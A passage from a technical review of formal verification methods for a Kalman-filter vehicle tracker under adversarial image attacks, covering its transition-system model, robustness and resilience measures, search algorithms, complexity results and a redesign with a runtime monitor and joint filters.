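The attacker had to change the measurements a great deal to suppress the warnings. When Ma and colleagues limited each change to 14 metres or 14 metres per second, the attacker suppressed none of the ten warnings. With a limit of 16 it suppressed four, and with 18 it suppressed all ten. They altered the measurements directly and did not show that a doctored image could produce such large errors. They also left out the step that matches measurements to objects, so no gate could reject the altered measurements. Their results cover two simulated scenarios with a simple driver model, and show what a well-timed attack could do if such large errors reached the Kalman filter.

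A Kalman filter protects a tracker against brief, isolated misses, but much less against an attacker who can sustain an attack or time it well. Changing the settings usually reduces one weakness but worsens another. For example, a tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for 60 frames resists short erasures, but after a hijack it also keeps a false track for two seconds.

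## How can the tracker be written as a model that a verifier can search?

To prove that no attack of a given size makes the tracker lose its vehicle, a verifier needs a description of everything an attacker could make the tracker do. Sun and colleagues had already supplied part of this description by defining the tracker as reliable on a video if no adversary can push the attacked track further than a set limit from the original. Their definition gives a yes-or-no answer and ignores the attacker's effort. Huang and colleagues made the problem searchable by writing the tracker as a labelled transition system that measures how much the attacker alters the images.

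### States and transitions

A state is the pair $q_k=(s_k,P_k)$, the filter's estimate and its covariance after frame $k$. The covariance has to be part of the state because it determines the gate and the gain. The initial state $q_0$ represents a detected vehicle that the operator has chosen to follow.

Each candidate detection gives one transition, so three detections in the gate give three possible next states. The verifier computes each state by running the filter's prediction and update with the corresponding detection as the measurement. In a further transition, the filter accepts no detection and keeps its prediction. Without an attack, the filter always accepts the nearest detection, so it takes only one of these transitions. The others represent what an attacker could force it to do.

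Nothing in this model is random. The Kalman filter is based on assumptions about random noise, but its calculation is deterministic, meaning the same state and detection always give the same next state. The video is also fixed in advance, so only the attacker's choices can vary.

### What the attacker can do and what it costs

In this model, the attacker can hide a real detection by changing the patch $x(z)$ around its position $z$ into a patch $\tilde{x}(z)$ that the network labels as empty. The size of the attack is the norm of this change, $\|\tilde{x}(z)-x(z)\|_p$.

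The attacker also knows the filter's matrices $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$, and can therefore work out where the filter will search next and plan several frames ahead. This assumption favors the attacker, but it suits verification because a guarantee against a well-informed attacker also covers one who knows less.

The model has no transition for a detection that the attacker invents or moves. In the extended paper, the Liverpool group acknowledges that the networks could also report a vehicle at the wrong position, but leaves this out because it considers the tracker well protected against such errors.

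Any algorithm that finds adversarial examples can supply the costs. The group used DeepConcolic and DeepFool. DeepFool moves a patch step by step towards the nearest part of the network's decision boundary. The model uses the tools' results in the same way whether or not they find the smallest possible change.

Since the filter takes the nearest detection, an attacker who wants it to accept the third-nearest must hide the first and second. The model records this as an ordering of the transitions that leave a state. For two transitions $t'$ and $t$, the notation $t' \prec t$ means that the attacker must hide the detection belonging to $t'$ before the filter will take $t$. If $\pi(t')$ is the cost of hiding that detection, the attack cost of forcing transition $t$ is

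$$\varphi(t)=\sum_{t' \prec t}\pi(t')$$

$\pi(t)$ is the effort needed to hide the detection that transition $t$ would accept, not the effort needed to make the filter take $t$. An attacker who wants the filter to take $t$ leaves that detection alone, so if $t$ accepts the nearest detection, the sum is empty and the total effort is zero. The extended paper describes the ordering as reflexive, which would mean that every transition comes before itself. The attacker would then have to hide the detection that the filter is supposed to accept, so the formula only makes sense if the ordering is strict.

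The attack cost of a whole track is the sum of the attack costs of all attacked frames. This total measures the attacker's effort, not the distance between the original and altered videos. If an attacker changes two separate patches by Euclidean distances of 3 and 4, the attack cost is 7, but the Euclidean distance between the two videos is 5.

The complete model is a tuple of six parts:

$$M=(Q,\;q_0,\;KF,\;L,\;\pi,\;\beta)$$

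Here $Q$ is the set of states (the filter's equations use the same letter for the process noise) and $q_0$ is the initial state. $KF$ is the set of permitted transitions, each a pair of states. $L$ lists the basic statements that are true in each state, $\pi$ gives the hiding costs, and $\beta$ is the ordering. The papers call this model a {PO}²-LTS, where "LTS" stands for labelled transition system and the two POs stand for "payoff" and "partial order".

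The labels $L$ come from conventional model checking, where a property is usually a temporal logic formula, such as "the system never reaches a state labelled *error*". The tracker's two properties do not use these labels. They concern costs and distances along a whole track, so the group states them as optimisation problems.

### An example with three cars and two attacked frames

Suppose three cars drive side by side at the same speed. Car A is the target, B is 7 pixels to its right (about one traffic lane), and C is 15 pixels to its right. The track is well established, so the gate has a radius of 17 pixels and contains all three cars. The attacker can alter two consecutive frames. In the first, the costs of hiding A, B and C are 3, 4 and 5. In the second, they are 2, 6 and 1. These costs are invented, but the filter's behaviour follows from its published settings (author's calculations).

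After the filter accepts a car's detection in the first frame, its next prediction is almost exactly at that car's position. The order of the second frame's detections, from nearest to farthest from the prediction, therefore depends on which car's detection the filter accepted in the first. If it accepted B's, the nearest car is B, followed by A and then C.

```
start
├── accept A: hide nothing, 0
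│   ├── accept A: hide nothing, 0         total 0
│   ├── accept B: hide A, 2               total 2
│   └── accept C: hide A and B, 2 + 6     total 8
├── accept B: hide A, 3
│   ├── accept B: hide nothing, 0         total 3
│   ├── accept A: hide B, 6               total 9
│   └── accept C: hide B and A, 6 + 2     total 11
└── accept C: hide A and B, 3 + 4
    ├── accept C: hide nothing, 0         total 7
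    ├── accept B: hide C, 1               total 8
    └── accept A: hide C and B, 1 + 6     total 14
```

Each path from the start to the right-hand edge is one possible track, and the path with a total of 0 is the original. The attacker could also hide all three cars in a frame, which would add 12 to the path's total in the first frame or 9 in the second. Including this option would add a fourth branch at each point and raise the number of tracks from 9 to 16.

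### Why the search is finite

A frame can be altered in infinitely many ways, because each pixel can take any brightness within a continuous range. But the filter receives only a list of positions, and two altered frames that hide the same detections give it the same list.

With three detections in the gate, the attacker has eight choices of which to hide, including hiding none. These lead to only four outcomes, because the filter either accepts one of the three or finds nothing. The ordering determines which choice takes the least effort for each outcome. To make the filter accept B in the first frame, the attacker only needs to hide A. Hiding C as well would take more effort without changing the result.

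If the gate never contains more than $n$ detections and the attacker alters $m$ frames, there are at most $(n+1)^m$ tracks. With four detections and four frames, the limit is 625 tracks. The number rises quickly with the length of the attack, but a computer can check every track if the attack is short.

The continuous part of the problem is confined to the hiding costs, which a tool can calculate one patch at a time without considering the filter. This separation works because a detection is either present or absent. If the attacker could also shift a detection by any small amount, every shift would lead to a slightly different state, and the tree would have infinitely many branches.

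### Robustness and resilience as optimisation problems

Both properties compare an attacked track $\tilde\rho$ with the original track $\rho$, which is the track the system produces without an attack and may differ from the vehicle's true path. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the two tracks' estimated positions at step $k$, and let $e$ be the last step of the run.

Robustness is the smallest attack cost that pushes the accumulated deviation above a tolerance:

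$$\text{minimise } \varphi(\tilde\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{e} d_k>\epsilon_{\text{robustness}}$$

Resilience is the smallest peak deviation among the tracks that are still off course at the end:

$$\text{minimise } \max_k d_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_e>\epsilon_{\text{resilience}}$$

The constraints describe failure, so in both cases the verifier searches for the least extreme failure. The user chooses the tolerances. The main worked example uses 120 for robustness (an average of 6 pixels per step over a 20-step run) and 1 for resilience.

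The resilience tolerance should be above zero, because an attacked track that returns to its target doesn't match the original track exactly. Once both filters accept the same detections again, the gap between their estimates shrinks by about 42% per frame on average. A gap of 20 pixels would still be about 0.05 pixels after 11 frames (author's arithmetic).

The table applies these definitions to the example. The attacker alters steps 8 and 9 of a run that ends at step 19, and the cars stay side by side throughout. The first column shows which cars the filter accepts in the two attacked frames. Deviations are in pixels.

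| Accepted | Attack cost | Accumulated deviation | Peak deviation | Final deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, A (original) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 2 | 77 | 8 | 7 |
| B, B | 3 | 84 | 8 | 7 |
| C, C | 7 | 180 | 17 | 15 |
| A, C | 8 | 165 | 17 | 15 |
| C, B | 8 | 172 | 16 | 15 |
| B, A | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| B, C | 11 | 172 | 17 | 15 |
| C, A | 14 | 85 | 10 | 7 |

With the group's tolerances, the robustness of this track is 7, the size of the smallest attack that pushes the accumulated deviation above 120. Its resilience is 8 pixels, the smallest peak deviation among the tracks that end more than 1 pixel off course. Including the seven tracks in which the attacker empties a frame would not change either figure.

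The attack that takes the most effort, C then A, is far from the most damaging. It also shows why the verifier has to continue each track to the end of the run. The last detection the attacker forces the filter to accept is the target's own, but the filter's estimate still has some sideways error from the previous frame. The next prediction is 5 pixels from A and only 2 from B, so the filter then follows B.

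### From an optimum to a verdict

The property holds if the optimum is greater than a threshold $\theta$ that the user sets. In the example, robustness holds for a threshold of 5, because every attack with an objective value of 5 or less keeps the accumulated deviation within 120. It fails for a threshold of 8, and the track C, C is a counterexample. If no attack can push the deviation above the tolerance, the optimum counts as infinite and the property holds for any threshold.

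This reverses the question in the first verification paper, where Huang and colleagues asked whether an attacker of a given ability would cause only a minor loss of precision. If the limits on cost and deviation are the same, both questions have the same answer. For example, no attack with a cost of 5 or less causes a deviation above 120 exactly when the minimum cost of causing such a deviation is above 5.

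The resilience threshold $\theta$ is a distance and does not involve attack cost. If the optimum is greater than $\theta$, every attacked track that stays within $\theta$ of the original recovers by the end of the run. To use such a result during operation, a defender would need an independent way to know how far the track had strayed.

The published definitions need some interpretation. The extended paper's formula for deviation subtracts one image patch from another, but the text describes a distance between locations. The reported final deviations include 0.01 and 0.06, which fit the small gaps that remain between two filters' position estimates after a recovery.

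A more important discrepancy is that the formula defines the peak as the largest deviation during the attack, but some reported peaks occur at the last step, long after the attack has ended. The results therefore seem to use the largest deviation over the whole run, as the table above does.

For example, suppose the filter accepts A and then B, with a deviation of less than 5 pixels during the attack, and B later turns off the road and takes the track 200 pixels away. If the peak covers only the attack, this track shows that a push of under 5 pixels can be enough to lose the vehicle for good. If it covers the whole run, the peak is 200 pixels, which mostly reflects where B went.

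### Passing one test and failing the other

The group gives two examples to show that the properties differ. In the first, the deviation is small but still growing at the end, so the group calls the track robust but not resilient. In the second, the deviation rises above the threshold at step 9, but the attacked track later rejoins the original, so the group calls it resilient but not robust.

Both examples judge robustness by a limit on the deviation at each step, which the group calls an "enhanced" threshold, but the formal definition adds up the deviations over the run, so the two tests can disagree. A track that stays within 6 pixels at every step accumulates at most 120 over 20 steps, but a track can exceed 6 pixels for a few steps and still have a low total. One attacked track in the group's results peaked at 30 pixels and accumulated only 51.

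The distinction also holds under the formal definitions. In the three-car example, the track A, B accumulates 77 pixels of deviation, within the tolerance of 120, but follows the wrong car until the end. It passes the robustness test only because the wrong car is close to the right one. The group's results include the opposite case, a track that accumulated a deviation of 139 but ended within a tenth of a pixel of the original.

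The first kind of failure is probably worse for someone who needs to know which vehicle the system is following. A lower robustness tolerance would catch this failure, but would also reject tracks that wander briefly and recover.

Neither "robustness" nor "resilience" has a settled meaning outside this work. The group points out that software engineers traditionally use "robustness" for a system's ability to function correctly when it receives invalid inputs, and that the standard IEEE vocabulary for software doesn't define "resilience". The group recommends that machine learning researchers align their terms with those of software engineering.

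The distinction between robustness and resilience also depends on the system having a memory. An image classifier on its own makes one decision per input, so its accumulated, peak and final deviations are the same, and it has no later step in which to recover. The group treats the two properties as equivalent in that case, provided that the size of the image change is also the measure of deviation.

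## How does the search find the cheapest damaging attack, and what did it find?

Huang and colleagues split the exhaustive search between two algorithms. The first lists every attacked track with its attack cost, and the second finds the least extreme failure in that list.

### Listing the tracks

The listing algorithm runs the tracker once without an attack to get the original track. It then takes the state just before the attack as the root of a tree. For an attack on steps 6 to 8, the root is the filter's estimate and covariance after step 5. From there the algorithm builds the tree one frame at a time:

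1. For each of the newest states in the tree, it finds the detections near the predicted position.
2. It runs the Kalman filter once for each of these detections, or without a measurement if there are none, and adds the resulting states to the tree.
3. It records the attack cost of each new transition.

After the last attacked frame, the tracker runs normally from each of the newest states until the end of the run. Every path through the tree is then a complete track with a known attack cost and a known deviation at each step.

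The search is breadth-first, so it finishes all the states for one frame before starting on the next. A depth-first search, which follows one track to its end before going back for the others, would produce the same list.

Huang and colleagues expand the whole tree because a track's final deviation is unknown until the run ends. They could have skipped parts of it (author's analysis), because a track's attack cost never falls as the attack continues. Once the search has found a damaging attack with an attack cost of 7, it can drop any unfinished track whose attack cost is already 7 or more. The same shortcut works for resilience, since a track's peak deviation never falls either. The full list is still useful to an engineer because it shows everything the modelled attacker could do, not just the best option.

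### Finding the optimum and the nearest miss

The selection algorithm divides the list into tracks that fail the property and tracks that satisfy it. Among the failing tracks, it takes the smallest attack cost (for robustness) or the smallest peak deviation (for resilience) as the optimum.

The algorithm then considers the tracks that satisfy the property and have an attack cost or peak deviation below the optimum. It picks the one with the highest value. This is the representative track, the attacked track that comes closest to the failure threshold without failing. Its attack cost or peak deviation is the representative value.

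Anyone who implements the extended paper's pseudocode will need to correct a few slips. The pseudocode adds tracks to each group with a set intersection where it needs a union, so both groups would stay empty. It also starts the optimum at zero, so if no track failed, the optimum would stay at zero and the verifier would report a failure for a safe system. The researchers' own results correctly give infinity in that case.

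The pseudocode also differs from the formal definition in how it calculates an attack's cost. It divides the total by the length of the attack, whereas the definition only adds up the costs. Dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which attack is cheapest, but it changes the reported figure. Elsewhere the group describes its figures as total changes to the images, so the results below are probably sums.

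### A scene with 17 possible tracks

Huang and colleagues work through one scene in full. The attacker can alter steps 6, 7 and 8, which cover 2.4 seconds of video, and the run ends at step 19. The tolerances are 120 pixels for accumulated deviation and 1 pixel for final deviation. The search found 17 tracks, including the original. The table shows ten of them in order of attack cost, with deviations in pixels.

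| Track | Attack cost | Accumulated deviation | Peak deviation | Final deviation | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 12 (original) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | passes | passes |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | passes | passes |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | fails | fails |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | passes | passes |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | fails | fails |
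| 17 | 11.82 | 2,430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 | fails | fails |
| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 | fails | passes |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | passes | passes |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | fails | passes |
| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 | fails | fails |

Eight of the 17 tracks (1, 4, 5, 6, 11, 15, 16 and 17) exceed the tolerance for accumulated deviation. Track 11 has the lowest attack cost of the eight, so the robustness is 6.81. Only track 10 and the original track have lower attack costs, so track 10 is the representative track, with a value of 3.10.

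Six of the eight tracks that fail the robustness test are still off course at the end. The other two, tracks 5 and 6, return to the target. The resilience is the smallest peak among the six, which is 53.65 pixels, or about 27 metres, on tracks 1 and 11. The representative value is the largest peak among the tracks that recover, which is 30.51 pixels on track 5.

The six losing tracks probably follow only three wrong vehicles (author's inference). Tracks 1 and 11 end equally far from the target and have almost the same accumulated deviation. Tracks 4, 15 and 16 all end about 937 pixels, or nearly half a kilometre, from the target, and track 17 ends 210 pixels from it.

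Huang and colleagues correctly conclude that an attacker limited to a cost of 3.10 cannot push the accumulated deviation above 120. Their results also show that raising the limit to 6.80 would not let the attacker do more damage, because no track has an attack cost between 3.10 and 6.81.

The group says that the system can recover if a defender keeps the peak deviation at or below 30.51 pixels. But no attacked track in this scene peaks between 30.51 and 53.65 pixels, so the results don't show how the system would respond to a 40-pixel error from some other cause, such as a badly aligned frame.

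The 53.65 pixels are also a poor measure of how strong the attack had to be. On tracks 1 and 11, the largest error comes at the end of the run, 11 steps after the attack, so it mostly reflects where the wrong car went.

### Why a more expensive attack can do less harm

Track 2 has almost three times the cost of track 11 but stays within both tolerances. Half of the fourteen tracks with a higher cost than track 11 keep the accumulated deviation below 120.

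There is no single size of disturbance at which the filter fails. It loses the vehicle at a disturbance of 6.81 and recovers at one of 20.01. Huang and colleagues compare tracks 9, 15 and 16 and suggest that the deviation is likely to grow dramatically once the disturbance exceeds what the system can endure. Those three tracks fit that description, with a deviation of 116 pixels at a disturbance of 9.91 and more than 5,400 at 11.65 and 12.61, but the rest of the list doesn't.

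In four pairs of tracks, the attack costs differ by exactly 6.81. The author infers that the higher-cost track in each pair most likely involves hiding one more detection, always the target's own in the last attacked frame. The pairs differ from one another in what the attacker did before that.

| Before the last alteration | Accumulated deviation | After adding it, for 6.81 more | Accumulated deviation | Ends on the target? |
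|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Track 12 (no attack) | 0 | Track 11 | 530 | no |
| Track 10 | 25 | Track 9 | 116 | yes |
| Track 3 | 7 | Track 2 | 103 | yes |
| Track 14 | 39 | Track 13 | 58 | yes |

Hiding this detection makes an undisturbed filter lose the vehicle. If the attacker prepares by disturbing the filter in an earlier frame, which adds 3.10 to the total the search minimizes, the filter recovers and the attack fails. The earlier interference presumably changed the filter's predicted position or widened its gate, so that it accepted another detection, or none, when the target disappeared.

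This is a good reason to list every track. A faster search might keep only the tracks that have strayed furthest after each frame, assuming they are the most dangerous. In this scene, it would discard the undisturbed track before the last attacked frame and so miss the cheapest attack that makes the tracker lose the vehicle.

### Which tracks are counterexamples?

Huang and colleagues reported in their first verification paper that their algorithms return useful counterexamples. In the extended paper, however, the tracks they highlight in the tree and draw on the images are the representative ones. Track 10 satisfies the robustness property and track 5 satisfies the resilience property, although a reader could easily mistake these attacked tracks for failures because they visibly leave the original track.

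Track 11 is a counterexample to robustness for any threshold of 6.81 or more, and the scene contains none for lower thresholds. Tracks 1 and 11 are the counterexamples to resilience for any threshold from 53.65 up to the next-smallest peak, 220.95.

A track's results can also differ between the two properties. Track 5 is the nearest miss for resilience but fails the robustness test by 19 pixels.

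An engineer can replay a counterexample track to find which frame and which neighbouring car caused the loss. A representative track shows how far off course the tracker can go and still recover.

### How much depends on the chosen tolerances?

The user sets both tolerances, but the main figures in this scene hardly depend on them (author's calculations). The robustness would be 6.81 for any tolerance from 25 to 530 pixels, because track 10 stays below that range and track 11 lies just above it. Final deviations are either below 0.1 pixels or above 53, so any resilience tolerance between those values would give the same result.

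The number of failures is more sensitive to the robustness tolerance. With a tolerance of 100, tracks 2 and 9 would fail too, making ten failures. With a tolerance of 140, tracks 5 and 6 would pass, and the same six tracks would fail both robustness and resilience. The two properties are defined differently, but in this scene they give different results for a track only if the tolerance is below about 139.

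The result also depends on which frames the attacker may alter. The attacker can leave any frame alone, so a longer attack that includes steps 6 to 8 can do everything the shorter one can. Robustness against the longer attack would be at most 6.81 and could be lower. The group's experiments allowed attacks to begin anywhere from step 4 to step 12. A figure for the whole track would require searching every permitted set of frames and taking the lowest result.

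Even that figure would apply only to one vehicle on one stretch of road, since other scenes have different traffic and require attacks of different sizes to hide a vehicle. The published results show that the method can find a small attack that causes a surprising failure, which a handful of test attacks might have missed. They don't give the probability that an attack of a given size would succeed on a new video.

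### How fast the tree grows

A breadth-first search takes time roughly proportional to the number of states in the tree, and that number grows exponentially with the number of attacked frames, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In the published scene, attacking three frames led to 17 tracks, so each frame multiplied the number of tracks by about 2.6 on average. At that rate, attacking 4 frames would produce about 44 tracks, 10 frames about 12,600, and 20 frames about 160 million (author's arithmetic). Twenty frames is 16 seconds of this video. The number of tracks would grow faster in denser traffic.

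The group says the method works for this tracker because the analysis runs offline and doesn't have to keep up with the video. For systems with hundreds or thousands of components, the group calls for a more streamlined technique that could run during operation.

### Why robustness is hard in general

Huang and colleagues also prove that the robustness problem is NP-complete for their class of transition systems. This means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

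The problem is to decide whether an attack within a given cost can push the accumulated deviation above the tolerance. It is in NP because checking a proposed attack only requires adding up its costs and deviations. The group shows that it is among the hardest problems in NP by translating the knapsack problem into it.

The usual knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. This is equivalent to choosing the least valuable set to leave behind that is heavy enough to bring the load under the limit. The robustness problem has the same form as this second version, with attack cost in place of value and deviation in place of weight. The task is to find the set with the lowest total cost whose total deviation exceeds a given amount.

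The translation gives each item one step and two states, "chosen" and "not chosen". Each state leads to both states of the next item. Passing through "chosen" adds the item's value to the attack cost and its weight to the accumulated deviation, while "not chosen" adds nothing. Thirty items need only 61 states, including the start, but these allow more than a billion paths. A fast algorithm for robustness would find the best path and so solve the knapsack problem.

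Suppose there are three items with costs of 2, 5 and 6 and deviations of 50, 100 and 130, and the total deviation must exceed 120. The item that costs 2 gives the most deviation for its cost, followed by the one that costs 6. Taking the best bargains first would therefore cost 8. The cheapest solution is the third item alone, at 6. (The numbers are invented.)

The published proof needs a small repair (author's analysis). It puts an item's value on the transition that chooses the item. The tracker needs a strict ordering, under which the attack cost comes only from the alternatives the attacker has to hide, so choosing an item would have zero cost. Putting the value on the "not chosen" transition fixes this, because the attacker must hide that transition to choose the item, which adds to the attack cost.

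The result also may not apply to the tracker, because the proof assigns deviations freely. The tracker's deviations come from a Kalman filter and real traffic, and the group doesn't show that these could reproduce every knapsack problem. The knapsack system is also compact because many of its paths lead to the same states. In the tracker, two different sequences of detections almost never lead to exactly the same estimate, so the paths form a tree. Building that tree is slow, but the computer can then find the cheapest failure in one pass through the list.

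### Is resilience equally hard?

In the 2024 journal version, Huang and colleagues claim that resilience is also NP-complete, citing *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis. That paper studies problems in which a function is minimized over one set of variables and maximized over another. It proves that for smooth functions of continuous variables under linear constraints, even deciding whether an approximate solution exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

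Resilience also contains a minimum and a maximum, but no opponent chooses the maximum. It is the largest deviation on a given track, which a computer finds by reading through 20 numbers. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that finding a local solution to a min-max problem remains hard when the permitted values of one set of variables don't depend on the other's. This later result doesn't cover resilience either, because it also deals with smooth functions of continuous variables.

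A fast method for resilience exists if the input lists every state and transition explicitly, as the knapsack translation does. The following argument is this report's own analysis, not from the published papers.

The search labels each state with its step and its deviation from the original track. It then picks a limit, deletes every state whose deviation exceeds it, and checks whether any remaining path leads from the start to a final state that is off course by more than the tolerance. If such a path exists, the resilience is at most the limit; otherwise, it is greater. The resilience always equals the deviation of one of the listed states, so the search only needs to try those values as limits. Each check halves the range of candidates, so a million states require about 20 checks, and each check processes every transition at most once.

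In the published scene, a limit of 50 pixels removes all six losing tracks, and the eleven that remain end on the target. Raising the limit to 53.65 brings back tracks 1 and 11, so the resilience is 53.65.

The method runs in polynomial time, so resilience on a listed system can be NP-complete only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For resilience, the search can discard every track that passes through a state exceeding the limit. The same method fails for robustness, which depends on both the total size of the attack and the track's total distance from the original. A partial track that needs a small attack but stays close to the original may turn out better or worse than one that needs a larger attack but is already far away, so the search has to keep both.

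This doesn't make the tracker quicker to verify. The input is a video and a set of filter settings, from which the computer still has to build the exponentially large tree before it can delete anything. Neither the cited theorem nor the deletion method establishes how hard resilience is when the input comes in that compact form, so the question remains open.

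## What design changes did the counterexamples suggest, and did they work?

Huang and colleagues attribute the tracker's failures to false alarms and missed detections. They think the gate and the Kalman filter handle most false alarms well enough, so their redesign concentrates on missed detections.

When the neural network misses the target vehicle, the Kalman filter receives either no measurement or a neighbouring vehicle's detection. The redesign adds a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when there is no measurement, and joint Kalman filters, which keep the target's filter from accepting a neighbour's detection.

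### An alarm for missing measurements

The monitor watches $\tau$, the sum of the filter's position variances on the two axes, and compares it with its value one frame earlier:

$$\Gamma_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_k\le\tau_{k-1}\\ 0 & \text{if } \tau_k>\tau_{k-1}\end{cases}$$

A value of 0 triggers the alarm. With the published settings, $\tau$ settles at about 33 square pixels on an established track. One skipped update raises it to 99, and the next accepted detection lowers it to 42 (author's calculations). Huang and colleagues plot the same pattern, with a smooth curve on an undisturbed track and a spike on an attacked one.

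For an established track, the monitor amounts to a simpler rule that raises the alarm in every frame where the filter accepts no detection.

The monitor misses failures in which the filter accepts some detection in every frame, because $\tau$ then stays low even if the detection is false or belongs to a neighbouring car. In the earlier example with three cars side by side, the monitor would catch the seven attacked tracks in which the attacker removes every detection from a frame, but miss the other eight. An attacker who knows about the monitor can evade it by leaving one neighbour visible, which also takes less effort than hiding every car. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor for sparse traffic and turn to joint filters where there are many vehicles.

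### Giving the neighbouring cars their own filters

In the joint design, one Kalman filter follows the target and others follow the vehicles around it. The tracker goes through these steps in each frame:

1. It computes a likelihood for every pair of a detection and a track.
2. It sorts the pairs from most to least likely and assigns detections to tracks in that order. Each track gets at most one detection, which must lie inside its gate, and no two tracks share a detection.
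3. It updates every filter that received a detection. The others keep their predictions.
4. It looks at the leftover detections near the target. If one lies close enough to a leftover detection from the previous frame, the tracker starts a new track there and uses the displacement between the two as its velocity. Otherwise it stores the detection for the next frame.
5. It drops any neighbour's track that has moved far from the target.

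The likelihood is the density of a normal distribution centred on the track's predicted position. In terms of the innovation covariance $S$ and the Mahalanobis distance $D$ between detection and prediction, it is

$$\ell=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{\det S}}\,e^{-D^2/2}$$

In the earlier example of a neighbour driving 14 pixels to one side, hiding the target for one frame was enough to make a single filter follow the wrong car. With joint filters, the neighbour's detection has a likelihood of 0.0021 under the neighbour's own filter and 0.0006 under the target's, so the neighbour's filter gets it. With no detection left, the target's filter keeps its prediction. The target reappears in the next frame at the position its filter predicted (author's calculations).

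Joint filters turn a wrong measurement into a missing one, which the monitor can detect. This is probably why joint filters and the monitor together work better than the monitor alone.

### The result on the same scene

When Huang and colleagues applied both changes to the scene in which they had found 17 tracks, only the original track remained. The monitor eliminated the tracks on which the filter had no detection at some step, and the joint filters prevented the ones that depended on a wrong detection. The robustness rose from 6.81 to infinity, because no attack of any size still pushed the track too far.

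The infinite value partly reflects a change in what counts as a successful attack. The monitor raises an alarm but doesn't put the tracker back on its vehicle. Deleting every track that raises an alarm limits the property to attacks that go unnoticed. That is still useful if somebody can respond to the alarm, for instance by finding the vehicle again by hand, but the published design doesn't include a response. Huang and colleagues also point out a practical limit on how much noise an attack can add, since too much makes an image unrecognisable.

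The resilience figure is harder to understand. The paper reports it as unchanged at 53.65 pixels, with the same representative value of 30.51. But no attacked tracks are left, so by the reasoning that made the robustness infinite, the resilience should be infinite too.

Their explanation is that once the filter has switched to a wrong vehicle, it has lost its information about the true one. A Kalman filter estimates the state of one object under certain assumptions, and they think it cannot recover from so large an error. This explanation concerns what would happen if something pushed the track 53.65 pixels off course, whether or not an attacker could cause that, which is a different question from the one the formal definition addresses.

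That is a reasonable question, but the old figure of 53.65 came from the single filter and may not hold for the new design. Joint filters might change how a displaced track behaves, because the wrong vehicle may already have its own filter competing for its detections. Measuring this would require deliberately displacing the target's filter and running the joint tracker from there. Huang and colleagues take the contrast between the two results as further evidence that robustness and resilience differ. The properties do differ, but the contrast is weak evidence for this because it comes from applying the definition to one property and not to the other.

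To improve resilience, the paper suggests giving the tracker more information, such as the target's appearance or the layout of the roads. For example, a tracker given the description "white van" could detect that it was following a dark saloon instead.

### A two-frame attack on the joint filters

No attacked track survived in the published scene, but one might in other traffic. In the three-car example, an attack still works, at least on paper (the analysis and figures are the author's). Car A is again the target, B is 7 pixels to its right, and each of the three cars now has an established filter.

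The attacker hides B in the first frame. The target's filter accepts A as usual, so there is no alarm, but B's filter gets no detection and becomes less certain. In the second frame, the attacker hides A instead and B is visible again, so the filters for A and B compete for B's detection.

| Filter | Distance from its prediction to B | Innovation variance | Likelihood of B's detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
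| B's filter, if B was visible in the first frame | 0 | 75 | 0.0021 |
| B's filter, if the attacker hid B in the first frame | 0 | 151 | 0.0011 |
| Target's filter | 7 | 75 | 0.0015 |

B's filter predicts B's position exactly, but its probability is now spread over a wider area, which lowers the density near the centre. The target's filter therefore gives B's detection a higher likelihood and takes it, and its next prediction is almost exactly at B's position. When all three cars are visible again, the target's filter continues to follow B and B's filter starts following A, so the two filters have swapped vehicles. The target's filter has accepted a detection in every frame, and the monitor has raised no alarm.

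With the hiding costs from the earlier example, this attack costs 6, compared with 2 for making a single filter follow B, so the joint filters make the attack harder but not impossible. The resulting track deviates as before, by at most 8 pixels and by 7 at the end. It satisfies the robustness property, which has a tolerance of 120, but it never recovers, so the redesigned tracker's resilience in this example is at most 8 pixels.

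Sorting the pairs by Mahalanobis distance would stop this particular swap by giving B's detection to B's filter, although it would also favour uncertain filters in other situations. Monitoring the neighbours' filters would reveal the first step of the attack, but would also raise an alarm whenever the detector missed any car near the target.

The example also shows why the original search can't be reused unchanged. Hiding B while A is visible can set up a swap between joint filters, although it achieves nothing against a single filter. A verifier therefore has to consider every combination of hidden detections and keep track of every filter's estimate and covariance. For four detections over four frames, this raises the maximum number of tracks from 625 to 65,536. Huang and colleagues don't describe a larger model for the new design, so it is unclear whether their second analysis covered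 attacks like this one.

### False alarms and bends in the road

Huang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the monitor, but the detector's ordinary misses suggest it could be high. At the 89.1% detection rate that Zhou and Maskell measured, about 90% of undisturbed 20-frame runs would contain at least one miss, and therefore an alarm, if misses were independent and no other car were inside the gate. At 95.8%, the best rate in any of their smaller test areas, the figure would still be 58% (author's arithmetic). Real misses tend to cluster, so the alarms would occur in fewer runs, but there would still be many alarms.

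Joint filters probably make this worse. When the detector misses the target in dense traffic, a single filter often accepts a neighbour's detection, so the monitor raises no alarm. With joint filters, the target's filter correctly skips its update, which triggers the alarm. An operator could wait for two or three consecutive empty frames before responding, but an attacker could then exploit one or two frames without a response.

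Huang and colleagues' experiments also revealed a weakness in the joint filters, which worked very well when the vehicle was driving straight but less well when the attack came on a bend. Without measurements, the filter's prediction continues in a straight line while the car turns. A car that takes a bend of 100 metres radius at 50 kilometres per hour will be about 20 pixels, or nearly three traffic lanes, from the prediction after three missed frames, even if the filter's estimate was perfect beforehand (author's calculations). The widened gate will still contain the target, but it may also contain several other cars.

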